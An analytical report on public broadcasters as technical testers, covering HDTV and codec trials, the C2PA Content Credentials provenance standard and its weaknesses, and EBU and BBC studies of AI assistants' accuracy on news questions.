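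In 1988 the networks, including the public network PBS, and the broadcasters' trade associations founded the Advanced Television Test Center, a non-profit laboratory in Alexandria, Virginia. The founders funded the laboratory, and the developers of the competing systems paid fees to have them tested.

From July 1991 until autumn 1992, the developers took turns bringing in their prototypes. The engineers sent each system's signal through a simulated broadcast channel and added noise, echoes and interference until the picture failed. They also measured how badly the new signal disturbed existing television broadcasts, since the two would have to share the airwaves for years. The cable industry's laboratory tested the systems for use on cable. Ordinary viewers rated recordings of the pictures at a laboratory in Ottawa.

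The Japanese public broadcaster NHK entered a partly analogue system. The other four high-definition entries were digital: two from General Instrument and MIT, one from Zenith and AT&T, and one from a consortium of Philips, Thomson, the Sarnoff research centre and the network NBC. In February 1993 a panel of the advisory committee eliminated NHK's system. The panel found that all four digital systems could fit high definition into an ordinary channel, but that each had faults and none was clearly the best. The committee prepared to test improved versions.

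A second round of tests would have cost the three digital groups more money, and at least two of them would have ended up with nothing. Wiley encouraged them to combine, and in May 1993 they formed the Grand Alliance, pooling their designs and sharing the patent income. The inconclusive result helped bring about the alliance, because a clear winner would have had little reason to share.

The partners disagreed over which parts to use, so the laboratory continued testing. In early 1994 it compared two methods of broadcasting the digital signal, and Zenith's won. It tested the complete prototype in 1995, and the FCC adopted most of the resulting standard in December 1996.

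The tests could compare only the systems that developers had entered. The transmission method used in Europe, for example, was not among the systems tested in 1991 and 1992. In 1999 Sinclair, a large owner of television stations, asked the FCC to allow that method, arguing that the chosen signal was hard to receive on indoor aerials. The FCC refused.

### Expert buyers with interests of their own

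Broadcasters had the knowledge to design these tests and would suffer if the results were wrong. They could also obtain the systems they tested. A developer that refused to send its prototype to Alexandria had no chance of having its system adopted as the American standard, whereas a frontier AI developer can refuse the British institute and still sell its model.

Codecs were also unusually easy to score. A codec is meant to sound or look good to people, so a panel of people can judge it directly, and the uncompressed original is a known right answer. Journalists who rate chatbots' answers about the news have no such original to hide among the answers, so they must first establish what a correct answer would be.

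However, some of the institutions with expertise also had a stake in the results. NBC helped to pay for the American laboratory while belonging to one of the competing consortia. NHK was both a broadcaster and a contestant. In Europe, the Institut für Rundfunktechnik (IRT), the research institute of the German-speaking public broadcasters, had helped to develop MPEG Layer II, the format used for digital radio, and held patents on it. The IRT encoded all the clips for the surround sound tests, including those in two formats that extended Layer II.

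There is no sign that this distorted the scores. Listeners did not know which codec they were hearing, several laboratories took part, and the EBU published its methods and detailed results. Broadcasters had also reported results unfavorable to formats they had backed. In 1994 the BBC and Deutsche Telekom tested eight surround codecs, six of them designed to play on existing MPEG decoders. None of the eight was good enough for high-quality use, and the six compatible ones did worse than the other two at the same bitrate. The MPEG committee then developed AAC, which existing decoders could not play.

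Interests could more easily affect which questions the testers asked. Radio World described a codec study that the laboratory of National Public Radio, the American public network, did for the network's own digital division. The laboratory tested which codec and bitrate were best for streaming, a question that suited the division, which paid for the study. Broadcasters were less likely to ask whether they were squeezing too many stations into the available spectrum, though some engineers did examine broadcasters' output. Spikofski and Siegfried (2003), in *DAB and CD quality*, assessed the sound of 33 digital radio stations, 48% of them public, and criticised the heavy processing that some stations apply where it substantially harms the sound.

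The EBU has also tested its own work. In a listening test, it evaluated a renderer whose specification it had written (EBU, 2018). A renderer is software that adapts a sound mix to different sets of loudspeakers.

Press coverage could also misrepresent the tests' purpose. After the second round of surround-sound tests, Fergal Ringrose wrote in the trade magazine TVBEurope that the EBU had "chosen" aacPlus as "a clear winner", although the EBU had published the scores to help its members choose for themselves.

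### What became of the engineering departments

The American laboratory closed after the FCC adopted the standard, because it had done the job it was founded to do. The European departments were meant to be permanent, but they depended on broadcasters whose budgets were shrinking and who had less influence over which codecs people used. Phone makers and streaming companies now largely decide that.

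Link (2002), an IRT engineer, wrote in *Internet Audio Quality and the Mushra Test* that preserving audio quality would remain an important task "at least for public broadcasters". The IRT closed at the end of 2020, after the broadcasters that owned it withdrew their funding. It had no other income large enough to replace that money, and its long record of useful tests did not oblige the broadcasters to keep funding it.

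The EBU still has a technical department in Geneva. The BBC's engineers left Kingswood Warren around 2010 and now work mainly in London and Salford. They have moved on to new problems, including how to prove where a video came from, and the BBC helped create Content Credentials, a standard for recording a media file's origin.

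## Content Credentials, a provenance standard co-founded by the BBC

Content Credentials are signed records inside a photograph, video or sound file that describe where the file came from and what people or software have done to it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which the BBC and five technology companies founded in 2021, writes the standard. Content Credentials are meant to help people check whether a clip with the BBC's logo really came from the BBC, whereas the broadcasters' codec tests measured how good a recording sounded after compression.

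### From Project Origin to C2PA

Microsoft dates its involvement to early 2019, when the director of a large news organisation watched several deepfakes and asked what anyone could do about them. Microsoft's researchers designed a system in which a publisher signs a digital fingerprint of a video on release and the viewer's browser or player checks it. Through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum, they found that the BBC, the Canadian public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada and *The New York Times* were working on the same problem. The four organisations set up Project Origin in 2020.

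Adobe had started a parallel project in 2019, the Content Authenticity Initiative, mainly to help creators get credit for their work. In February 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, the chip companies Arm and Intel, and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA to write one standard for both projects. The BBC was the only news organisation among the founders, which did not include the other two from Project Origin.

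### The parts of a credential

C2PA (2025) describes a credential, which engineers call a manifest, as having three parts: statements about the file ("assertions"), a "claim" that ties them together, and a signature. A camera or an editing program creates one as follows:

1. It writes the assertions. Two are compulsory: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a "hard binding" to the file.
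2. For the hard binding, it calculates a hash of the file, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.
3. It collects the assertions in the claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
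4. It attaches a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to a particular product.
5. If it is online, it can add a timestamp from an independent service, as evidence that the file existed at that moment.

A program called a validator recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks up whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. If someone has altered the picture, the hashes differ. If a forger signs a fake with a home-made certificate, the hashes match but the validator reports the signer as untrusted. Web browsers check the identity of websites in much the same way.

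### One photograph, from camera to reader

Sony, Canon, Nikon and Leica have all released cameras that support the standard. When a broadcaster's photographer takes a picture of a flood with one of them, the camera signs the file immediately. The camera cannot get a timestamp without an internet connection, but someone can add one later if the signing certificate has not expired.

A picture editor in the newsroom crops and brightens the photograph. The image no longer matches the camera's hash, so the editing program writes a second manifest, which lists the changes, includes the original as a "parent" and records whether the parent's manifest was valid. The broadcaster's website then makes copies in several sizes, and each copy needs its own signature.

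The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, advises publishers to remove all earlier manifests and sign a new one that contains only what they are willing to vouch for (IPTC, 2026). This "clean slate stamping" protects people whose names or locations might be in the camera's record, and few tools can yet remove single items reliably. It also breaks the chain of provenance, so readers can confirm that the broadcaster published the photograph but have to trust the newsroom that a camera took it.

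Most readers never see Content Credentials. To see them, they have to install a browser extension or use a site such as LinkedIn, which puts a small "cr" icon on images with valid credentials. But LinkedIn removes the credential data from the copy it displays, so a reader can't download the image and check it independently.

At IPTC's meeting in Toronto in April 2026, CBC/Radio-Canada and the EBU showed that Content Credentials can work all the way from camera to video player. They used a Sony camera, Adobe's editing software, a publishing tool built by the EBU and an open-source video player. The organisers had chosen every tool in the demonstration. Some broadcasters use Content Credentials regularly. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast, and Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, signs its journalism.

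### What a valid signature proves

A valid credential shows which certificate holder signed the file and that the protected parts have not changed since. It does not show that the picture is true, as C2PA plainly states. A broadcaster could sign a real photograph of an old flood with a caption about a new one, and every check would succeed. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that how far to trust the content depends on how far you trust the signer.

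They also think an ordinary camera that works offline cannot give high-confidence results unless its maker builds in a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware. Adam Horshack demonstrated how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image, and in November 2025 Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, another validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

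The Nikon case appears in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026). Most of the researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the NSA. They found that an attacker can replace a file's timestamp because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS location outside the protected part of the file, so the researchers could insert a false location without breaking the signature. Pictures from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the files.

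Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the system for journalism or legal evidence. In July 2026, IPTC responded to such concerns by saying that recent versions had fixed the early problems, for example by requiring secure timestamps. That response is too reassuring, because the researchers analyzed versions up to 2.4, released in April 2026, and report that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions and version 2.4 none. IPTC also cites a NIST review, but that document is an overview of technical approaches, not a security audit.

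Most of these examples concern the date, the place and the status of the signer, not the pixels. But a newsroom that receives a war photograph often needs to know when and where someone took it.

### The BBC's vote

The IPTC's July 2026 list of C2PA's steering committee has ten members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony and Truepic. C2PA (2026) announced on 27 July that TikTok had joined them. The BBC is the only broadcaster among the eleven. At least six of the others offer AI tools that generate images or video, so the companies whose output the standard is meant to help people recognise have a large say in writing it, as interested companies do on many formal standards committees.

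The coalition's charter, which follows a template from the Joint Development Foundation, gives each steering member one vote. The steering committee approves every version of the specification and tries to do so by consensus. If it can't, a version needs votes from three-quarters of the members who have attended at least half of the last four meetings. If all eleven members vote, that means nine votes, so the BBC needs eight allies to pass a proposal and two to block one. Google, Meta and TikTok, which run some of the largest platforms, together have just enough votes to block a rule that platforms must preserve credentials. Outsiders could not easily find out whether they had done so, because members may not disclose committee information without approval.

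A three-quarters vote can also expel a member, demote it to a membership class without a seat, or close the coalition. The BBC pays fees as a steering member and has one vote. If it left, it could keep using the standard, because the members license the text openly and make their essential patents available free of charge.

Members are not required to use the standard fully. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in March 2026 that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its own AI tool. A company's seat on the committee is therefore weak evidence that it uses the standard in its products.

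The steering committee also has final authority over the trust list. Since June 2025, companies have had to go through a conformance programme, run by a task force, and sign a legal agreement to join the list. C2PA froze its interim list on 1 January 2026. At first, companies declared for themselves that their products met the requirements. Scott Perry, who helped design the programme, acknowledged in a talk that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable", according to Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), and said that independent checks would come later. C2PA calls the programme "transparent and unbiased". Golaszewski and colleagues found in 2026 that it still relied largely on companies' own reports and did not examine source code, whereas the EBU's engineers had measured the codec files themselves.

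### Why IPTC keeps its own list

Publishers originally signed manifests with their own certificates. Version 2.0 of the standard, published in January 2024, restricted signing to approved hardware and software. The validator can therefore confirm that Photoshop, for example, produced the file, but not that *Le Monde* published it. Publishers now add their names with a second signature, the "identity assertion", specified by a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group.

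C2PA leaves it to others to decide which of these second certificates belong to real news organisations. IPTC had begun keeping a list of verified news publishers with Project Origin, and took over the project in 2024. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada took part in IPTC's first trial, using certificates from Truepic. Publishers apply by questionnaire, and IPTC approves or rejects them. According to IPTC's account of the handover, Bruce MacCormack of CBC/Radio-Canada became chair of the committee in charge, and Charlie Halford of the BBC led the group that writes the rules for certificates. Public broadcasters therefore have much more influence over this list than over C2PA's.

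The list confirms a signer's identity as a news organisation, not the quality or truth of its journalism. A partisan or state-controlled outlet could in principle qualify. This is reasonable for an identity register, but readers may take inclusion as an endorsement. In a study of more than 6,000 people in Britain, the United States and Norway, showing more provenance information generally increased trust in the publisher, with the least trusted brands gaining more. If that holds in everyday use, publishers have a good reason to adopt credentials, but the outlets that readers doubt most may also benefit most from a label that doesn't assess accuracy.

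C2PA now recommends the identity method, and validators that support it have to recognise IPTC's list. Software makers have been slower to support it. In July 2026 IPTC listed seven commercial signing tools that had passed the conformance programme and knew of only one with built-in support for its recommended approach. An identity certificate costs from hundreds to the low thousands of dollars a year, and connecting a signing system to a newsroom's software costs more. Suspilne Ukraine got its certificates free from SSL.com, a certificate company, but the public broadcaster relies on the company's goodwill to renew them.

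### Tests of what platforms and publishers keep

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove credentials. Journalists have tested whether platforms use the credentials before removing them. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that only one of the eight told users the video was not real. In autumn 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

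Indicator repeated the test in early 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC traced some failures to mismatched formats. Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest could read OpenAI's but not Google's. LinkedIn recognised both but missed Meta's images, which carried an older kind of label.

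These audits measured labels on AI content and did not test whether news photographs kept their credentials. A platform can read an item's credentials, apply a label and then delete them. TikTok says it has labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated, using credentials, watermarks and creators' own declarations, but this total does not show how much AI-generated content it misses.

On 1 November 2026, IPTC's monthly survey *Metawatch* (2026) checked 7,350 images from 477 news publishers in 122 countries. Only 0.54% of them, about 40 images, had C2PA data. The survey checks the main image from up to 20 recent articles per publisher. IPTC notes in *About Metawatch* that the survey cannot show whether a publisher never added the data or its delivery network stripped it, and that some sites may send the survey software different files from those readers see.

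IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists 15 signed images out of the 6,845 in the July survey. OpenAI had signed six of them, Adobe three, Canva two, and IPTC four, all on its own website. None had a news publisher's own signature. The BBC and its partners designed the system to authenticate journalism, but the most common signature on news sites was from OpenAI, which makes AI image generators.

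Older forms of photo data show that publishers can fix this. In 2019, none of the *USA Today* images that researchers sampled carried a credit or copyright notice, but in 2026 IPTC found one in 95% of the paper's images. Across the industry, however, the share of news images with no embedded data rose from 80% in 2018 to 89% in September 2026, although the two surveys sampled images differently.

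C2PA's solution is to store a copy of the manifest in a database and put an invisible watermark in the picture that software can use to find the copy. The watermark can survive cropping or a screenshot. Google does this with its own watermark, SynthID, and OpenAI has said that it will use SynthID too. But attackers can remove a watermark if the company publishes how it works, so the dependable ones are proprietary, and a broadcaster that uses one has to rely on the company behind it.

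### Privacy

*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025), by the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit research group, objects that credentials can carry precise locations and connect files to commercial and government identity systems. Users can remove only some kinds of information, and what they remove may sometimes still be accessible. The report draws much of its evidence from C2PA's own study of potential harms, which acknowledges that use of the tools "may result in human rights violations" and that governments could abuse them.

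C2PA's main answer is that the system is opt-in. It also took personal and publisher identity out of the core standard in version 2.0. IPTC adds that a source can prove their identity privately to a newsroom, which then signs the material under its own name. This works well for a source who trusts an established broadcaster, but does less for someone who posts a video of police violence directly to the internet.

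The opt-in defence also depends on how people treat files without credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a manifest "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". But IPTC hopes that one day a missing credential "will be signal enough" that content might not be trustworthy. The World Privacy Forum has the stronger argument, because if platforms and readers come to suspect unsigned pictures, people with good reasons for anonymity will lose credibility by opting out.

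Software can also disclose a user's identity without the user choosing to. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A film-maker gives her name, email address and country when she installs editing software, and uses it with credentials switched on because her distributors require it. If she then leaks footage to reporters, the file could identify her.

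Google left the Pixel's location data outside the signature. This protects privacy by letting a user delete the location without invalidating the credential, but it also let Golaszewski and colleagues insert a false one. They propose additional signatures that would allow deletion but reveal tampering.

### Labelling laws in 2026

Several governments now require labels on AI-generated content. In March 2026 Indicator listed California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam as places where such rules had passed or were about to take effect. The EU's code of practice recommends using both signed data and a watermark, which favours Content Credentials without making them compulsory. Masnick reports that Anthropic added watermarks to text its models write because of the EU's requirements. The British government announced a trial of credentials on its own material in October, according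 to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

The EU's rules require those who generate content to mark it, but do not directly require platforms to display the label, which was the weakest point in Indicator's audits. Those audits were done too early to show what the laws have achieved.

Young and colleagues warn that labelling can backfire through what they call reversal attacks, which make real content look fake or fake content look real. For example, someone could use AI to make a trivial change to a genuine news photograph, so that a platform labels the whole picture as AI-generated. Young and colleagues want validators to show which part of a picture AI has changed, and platforms to let users download the complete manifest.

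## Public broadcasters' tests of AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can search the web and answer questions about the news, often by drawing on broadcasters' articles. The BBC tested four of them in December 2024, and in 2025 it repeated the test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 21 other public broadcasters. The broadcasters did not need the developers' permission to test these products, and they could check many of the answers against their own reporting. But they compete with the assistants for audiences, so they have a reason to grade them harshly.

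### The BBC's first test

The BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use BBC sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks these companies' software from its websites but lifted the block for the test, according to Tobitt (2025) in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*. BBC journalists who knew the subjects then rated the answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, impartiality and context.

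The journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers and at least some issues in about nine out of ten. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in more than 60% of its answers, and Perplexity did best, with just over 40%. Gemini wrongly stated that the National Health Service recommends methods other than vaping to smokers who want to quit. Copilot got the number of prisoners freed under an early release scheme wrong by a factor of three. Of the 62 answers that quoted BBC articles, 13% contained quotations that the assistant had altered or that did not appear in the article. Pete Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some mistakes but perhaps not so many.

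### Twenty-two broadcasters

The second study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), tested whether the problem extended beyond one broadcaster and one language. It covered 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The organisers chose 30 core questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and favoured subjects that most of the broadcasters had covered.

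Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, starting a new chat each time. The Finnish broadcaster Yle did this in Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of answers, or 2,760 possible answers. After refusals, technical failures and journalists' absences, 2,709 remained. The organisers removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated the answers. An accuracy issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

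The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing caused the most trouble, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy with 20% and missing context with 14%. These are the percentages of each assistant's answers with a significant issue. The columns for context, facts and quotations come from the raw counts in the EBU's appendix:

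| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing | Context | Facts | Quotations, where used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 23 | 18 | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 13 | 14 | 20 |

Gemini had by far the worst total but the smallest share of factual errors. Its main fault was failing to show where its information came from, so a reader who saw only the total would mistakenly think it was the assistant most likely to get the news wrong.

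Some mistakes were basic. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, although he had died in April, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Perplexity invented two quotations about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham and altered a third. Other mistakes were harder to spot. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source it cited, researchers had studied only 29 of the events in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those.

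### Margins of error

If a share p of n independent answers is faulty, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an assistant with 675 answers and a score of 37%, the margin of error is 3.6 points, so the test does not show a real difference between Copilot's 37% and ChatGPT's 36%. Perplexity's 30% is six points below ChatGPT's score, slightly more than the five-point margin of error on the difference between them.

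But the answers were not independent, because they came from only 30 questions, some much harder than others. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. To account for this dependence, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers to each question and ρ measures how similar those answers are in quality. Each assistant answered each question about 22 times, and the spread between questions suggests a ρ of roughly 0.05, which doubles the variance and raises the margin of error to just over 5 points. Perplexity's lead over ChatGPT could therefore be due to luck, although comparisons between assistants are somewhat more reliable than their separate scores because all four answered the same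 questions. Gemini's total is too high to be due to luck.

The share of answers with a significant issue also varied widely between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. Chance alone does not explain this range. Each set contained only about 120 answers, but if the true rate had been 45% everywhere, nearly all the results would have fallen between 36% and 54%. The EBU suggests that the assistants may be weaker in some languages, or that some broadcasters' websites may be harder to search. It also accepts that journalists probably applied the scale differently, and it urges caution in comparing countries or languages because it did not design the study for that.

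### How the design affected the scores

Every prompt began with an instruction to use the sources of the broadcaster running the test, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The broadcasters wanted to see what the assistants did with their journalism, but few people would ask a question that way. The EBU suspects that the instruction affected Gemini in particular. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, typically by writing "according to Radio France" with no link or a link to a different organisation. No other assistant did so in more than 4% of its answers.

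Excluding Gemini lowers the share of answers with a significant issue from 45% to 34%, and the share with a significant sourcing issue from 31% to 18%. The instruction doesn't explain all of Gemini's sourcing problems, because 42% of its answers had no direct link to any source.

Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies' software from their websites but lifted those blocks while collecting the answers. Ordinary users therefore get answers that rely more on other sources. Lifting the blocks could have raised or lowered the scores, since an assistant that cannot read an article cannot quote it correctly but is also less likely to misquote it.

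A team at each broadcaster checked that its journalists had good evidence for every significant issue they reported, and a central team then reviewed the data. This procedure would remove unfounded complaints but miss many of the faults that the journalists had overlooked. Everyone involved worked for an organisation whose content was at stake. The EBU does not report how often two journalists gave the same answer the same rating. In its earlier surround-sound tests, by contrast, at least two laboratories tested each codec.

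The journalists also applied public broadcasters' editorial standards, which include strict impartiality. A reviewer for the German broadcaster ARD objected when Gemini attributed to ARD's news programme the view that it is "crucial" to limit global warming. ARD has good reason to object, but many readers would not feel misled.

By the time the EBU published the results in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model behind free ChatGPT, with a version of GPT-5. The scores are now mainly useful as a baseline for later tests.

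### Whether the assistants had improved

Only the BBC took part in both studies, so only its results can show a trend. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. The margin of error on this 14-point fall is about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin of error of about 7 points and could be due to chance.

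The BBC also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first study to free versions in the second, which should have made the second set of answers worse. But the second study's core questions had to be chosen further in advance, so they probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. Nobody has measured either of these opposing effects, so although the assistants probably improved, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

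### The toolkit and a better repeat

With the report, the broadcasters published the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to marking assistants' answers. By its criteria, a good answer is accurate, gives the necessary context, separates fact from opinion and shows its sources. The toolkit defines 38 kinds of failure, 14 of them about sourcing, and illustrates them with real examples. It lists "altered quotes" and "fabricated quotes" as separate categories, for instance. Developers can use the list to test their own products, and outside researchers can use it to mark answers without inventing a scheme.

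The main obstacle to repeating the study is labour. Some journalists needed several hours to check one answer. Even at an average of one hour each, checking all 3,062 answers, including those to optional local questions, would have taken one person almost two years of full-time work. The EBU says it needs a less labour-intensive method before the study can become a regular benchmark. Language models could do some of the marking if journalists regularly checked a sample of the marks in every language.

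A repeat should also use more questions. If each assistant's 675 answers covered 150 questions instead of 30, the margin would fall from just over 5 points to about 4. The organisers should ask some of the questions without naming a broadcaster, and some with the usual blocks in place, to learn how much each condition matters. Journalists who share a language but work for different broadcasters could rate the same answers, which would show how much of the spread between broadcasters came from the raters.

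The most useful addition would be a human baseline, equivalent to the hidden original in the EBU's codec tests. The organisers could have journalists write short answers to some of the questions and mix them in with the assistants' answers. If the reviewers found significant issues in 15% of the journalists' answers, readers could compare an assistant's 30% with that figure instead of with zero.

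### Why another test found 90% accuracy

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also used BBC journalism but reported much better results. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers' software collected articles from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option multiple-choice questions a day for each service. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with web search on.

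Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 95.6% of its answers correct, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%) and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%). GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash was answering questions it had written, but the researchers estimate that this gave it an advantage of no more than about 1%.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the multiple-choice format, in which a chatbot can see what kind of fact to look for and can guess. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options, and accuracy was 87% with them and about 71% without.

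The studies also scored different things, since a multiple-choice question tests one fact and the journalists judged everything in an answer. An answer with five separate claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, would contain at least one mistake 23% of the time. A chatbot could also get a multiple-choice question right while citing a useless source or leaving out important context, and those faults count heavily in the EBU's 45%. The closest comparison is therefore with the EBU's accuracy score. About 80% of the answers in the broadcasters' study had no significant accuracy issue, while 71% of those in the academic study were correct without multiple-choice options. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the questions, models and definitions of a mistake all differed.

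The models had also improved between the two studies, though the available figures cannot show by how much. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar pattern in other tests, in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement.

Suzgun and colleagues found serious weaknesses despite the high scores. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse. They also changed a detail in some of the English questions to create a false premise. For example, one question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche, when the details in the article were about the nine people who died. Four chatbots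 that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored 19–70% on these, with GPT-5 lowest.

Both studies used public broadcasters' reporting to judge the chatbots. Suzgun and colleagues chose the BBC partly because its regional services have their own local journalists and apply the same standards. This makes its daily output a good source of questions that no model can have seen in training. But because answers are judged against BBC reporting, the score partly measures agreement with the BBC. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors come from India. A BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language sources gave 10–12%, and the researchers marked the higher figure wrong.

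The academic method is easy to repeat because it is mostly automated and the researchers have released their code and data. The broadcasters' method takes more labor but finds faults that multiple-choice questions cannot reveal.

### Tests since October 2025

When the EBU (2025) published the results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No new round seems to have followed. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

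NPR, the American public radio network and one of the participants, has since run a narrower test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", which refers to a Russian attack. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. NPR counted a search as a failure when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information, which happened in 18 of 120 searches, or 15%.

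The two rates are hard to compare because the definitions of failure differ, and 30 questions is again a very small sample. Google called the questions "rare" and said many answers NPR counted as failures contained useful context. Still, NPR published a result that favours chatbots over the search results that send readers to news sites, which suggests a broadcaster can report findings against its own commercial interest.

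### Competitors as judges

Broadcasters have an incentive to judge AI assistants too harshly, because the assistants compete with them for audiences, whereas the usual worry about independent evaluators is that they will be too kind to the companies they test. A survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that one in five people in Britain now use AI for news, although the BBC still dominates (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). The EBU's report on the assistants cites a fall of 25–30% in the *Financial Times*'s traffic from search.

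The same report asks for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content. It also urges policymakers and regulators to consider how prominent public broadcasters' content is in assistants' answers. Radiodays Europe describes a related campaign by the EBU and its partners, "Facts In, Facts Out", which demands that AI companies get permission before using news content and pay for it. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German international broadcaster DW's page about the study, the EBU and its members also want regulators to enforce existing laws on media pluralism, digital services and information integrity. CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and low scores for AI assistants strengthen the broadcasters' position in these disputes.

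The demands may be justified, since a publisher can legitimately object both to a company using its article and to the company misquoting it. But for judging how reliable assistants are, measures of factual accuracy and context are more useful than measures that mainly concern harm to the broadcasters, such as whether assistants wrongly attribute opinions to them.

The broadcasters hid the assistants' names, used real questions instead of trick ones, published the raw counts and prominently reported the BBC's improved score, all of which make deliberate bias less likely. Journalists may still have recognised some assistants by their style, since Copilot's answers were noticeably short and Gemini's often had no links.

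Some of the broadcasters' interests, however, align with those of AI developers. The EBU says that its members already work closely with many AI developers, and the BBC sits on the steering committee of C2PA, the provenance coalition, alongside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. After its first test, the BBC called for a regulator or research institute to evaluate AI news answers regularly. Such a body could use the broadcasters' questions and journalists but make the final scoring decisions itself.

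### Who pays for continued testing

The BBC gets most of its income from the television licence fee, which households pay and the government sets. This money does not depend on AI companies, and ministers cannot easily stop it in the middle of a test. But nobody requires the BBC to test assistants, so the work competes with programmes for money whenever the budget shrinks. The BBC's current charter expires at the end of 2027, and the government could change how the corporation is funded when the charter is renewed. The closure of the IRT had already shown that broadcasters' technical work is vulnerable.

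American public broadcasting lost its federal funding soon after NPR's journalists took part in the 2025 study. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion it had set aside for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal funds to local stations, and the corporation then announced it would close. NPR received only about 1% of its budget directly from the government, but it depends on fees from local stations, many of which had relied on the corporation's grants.

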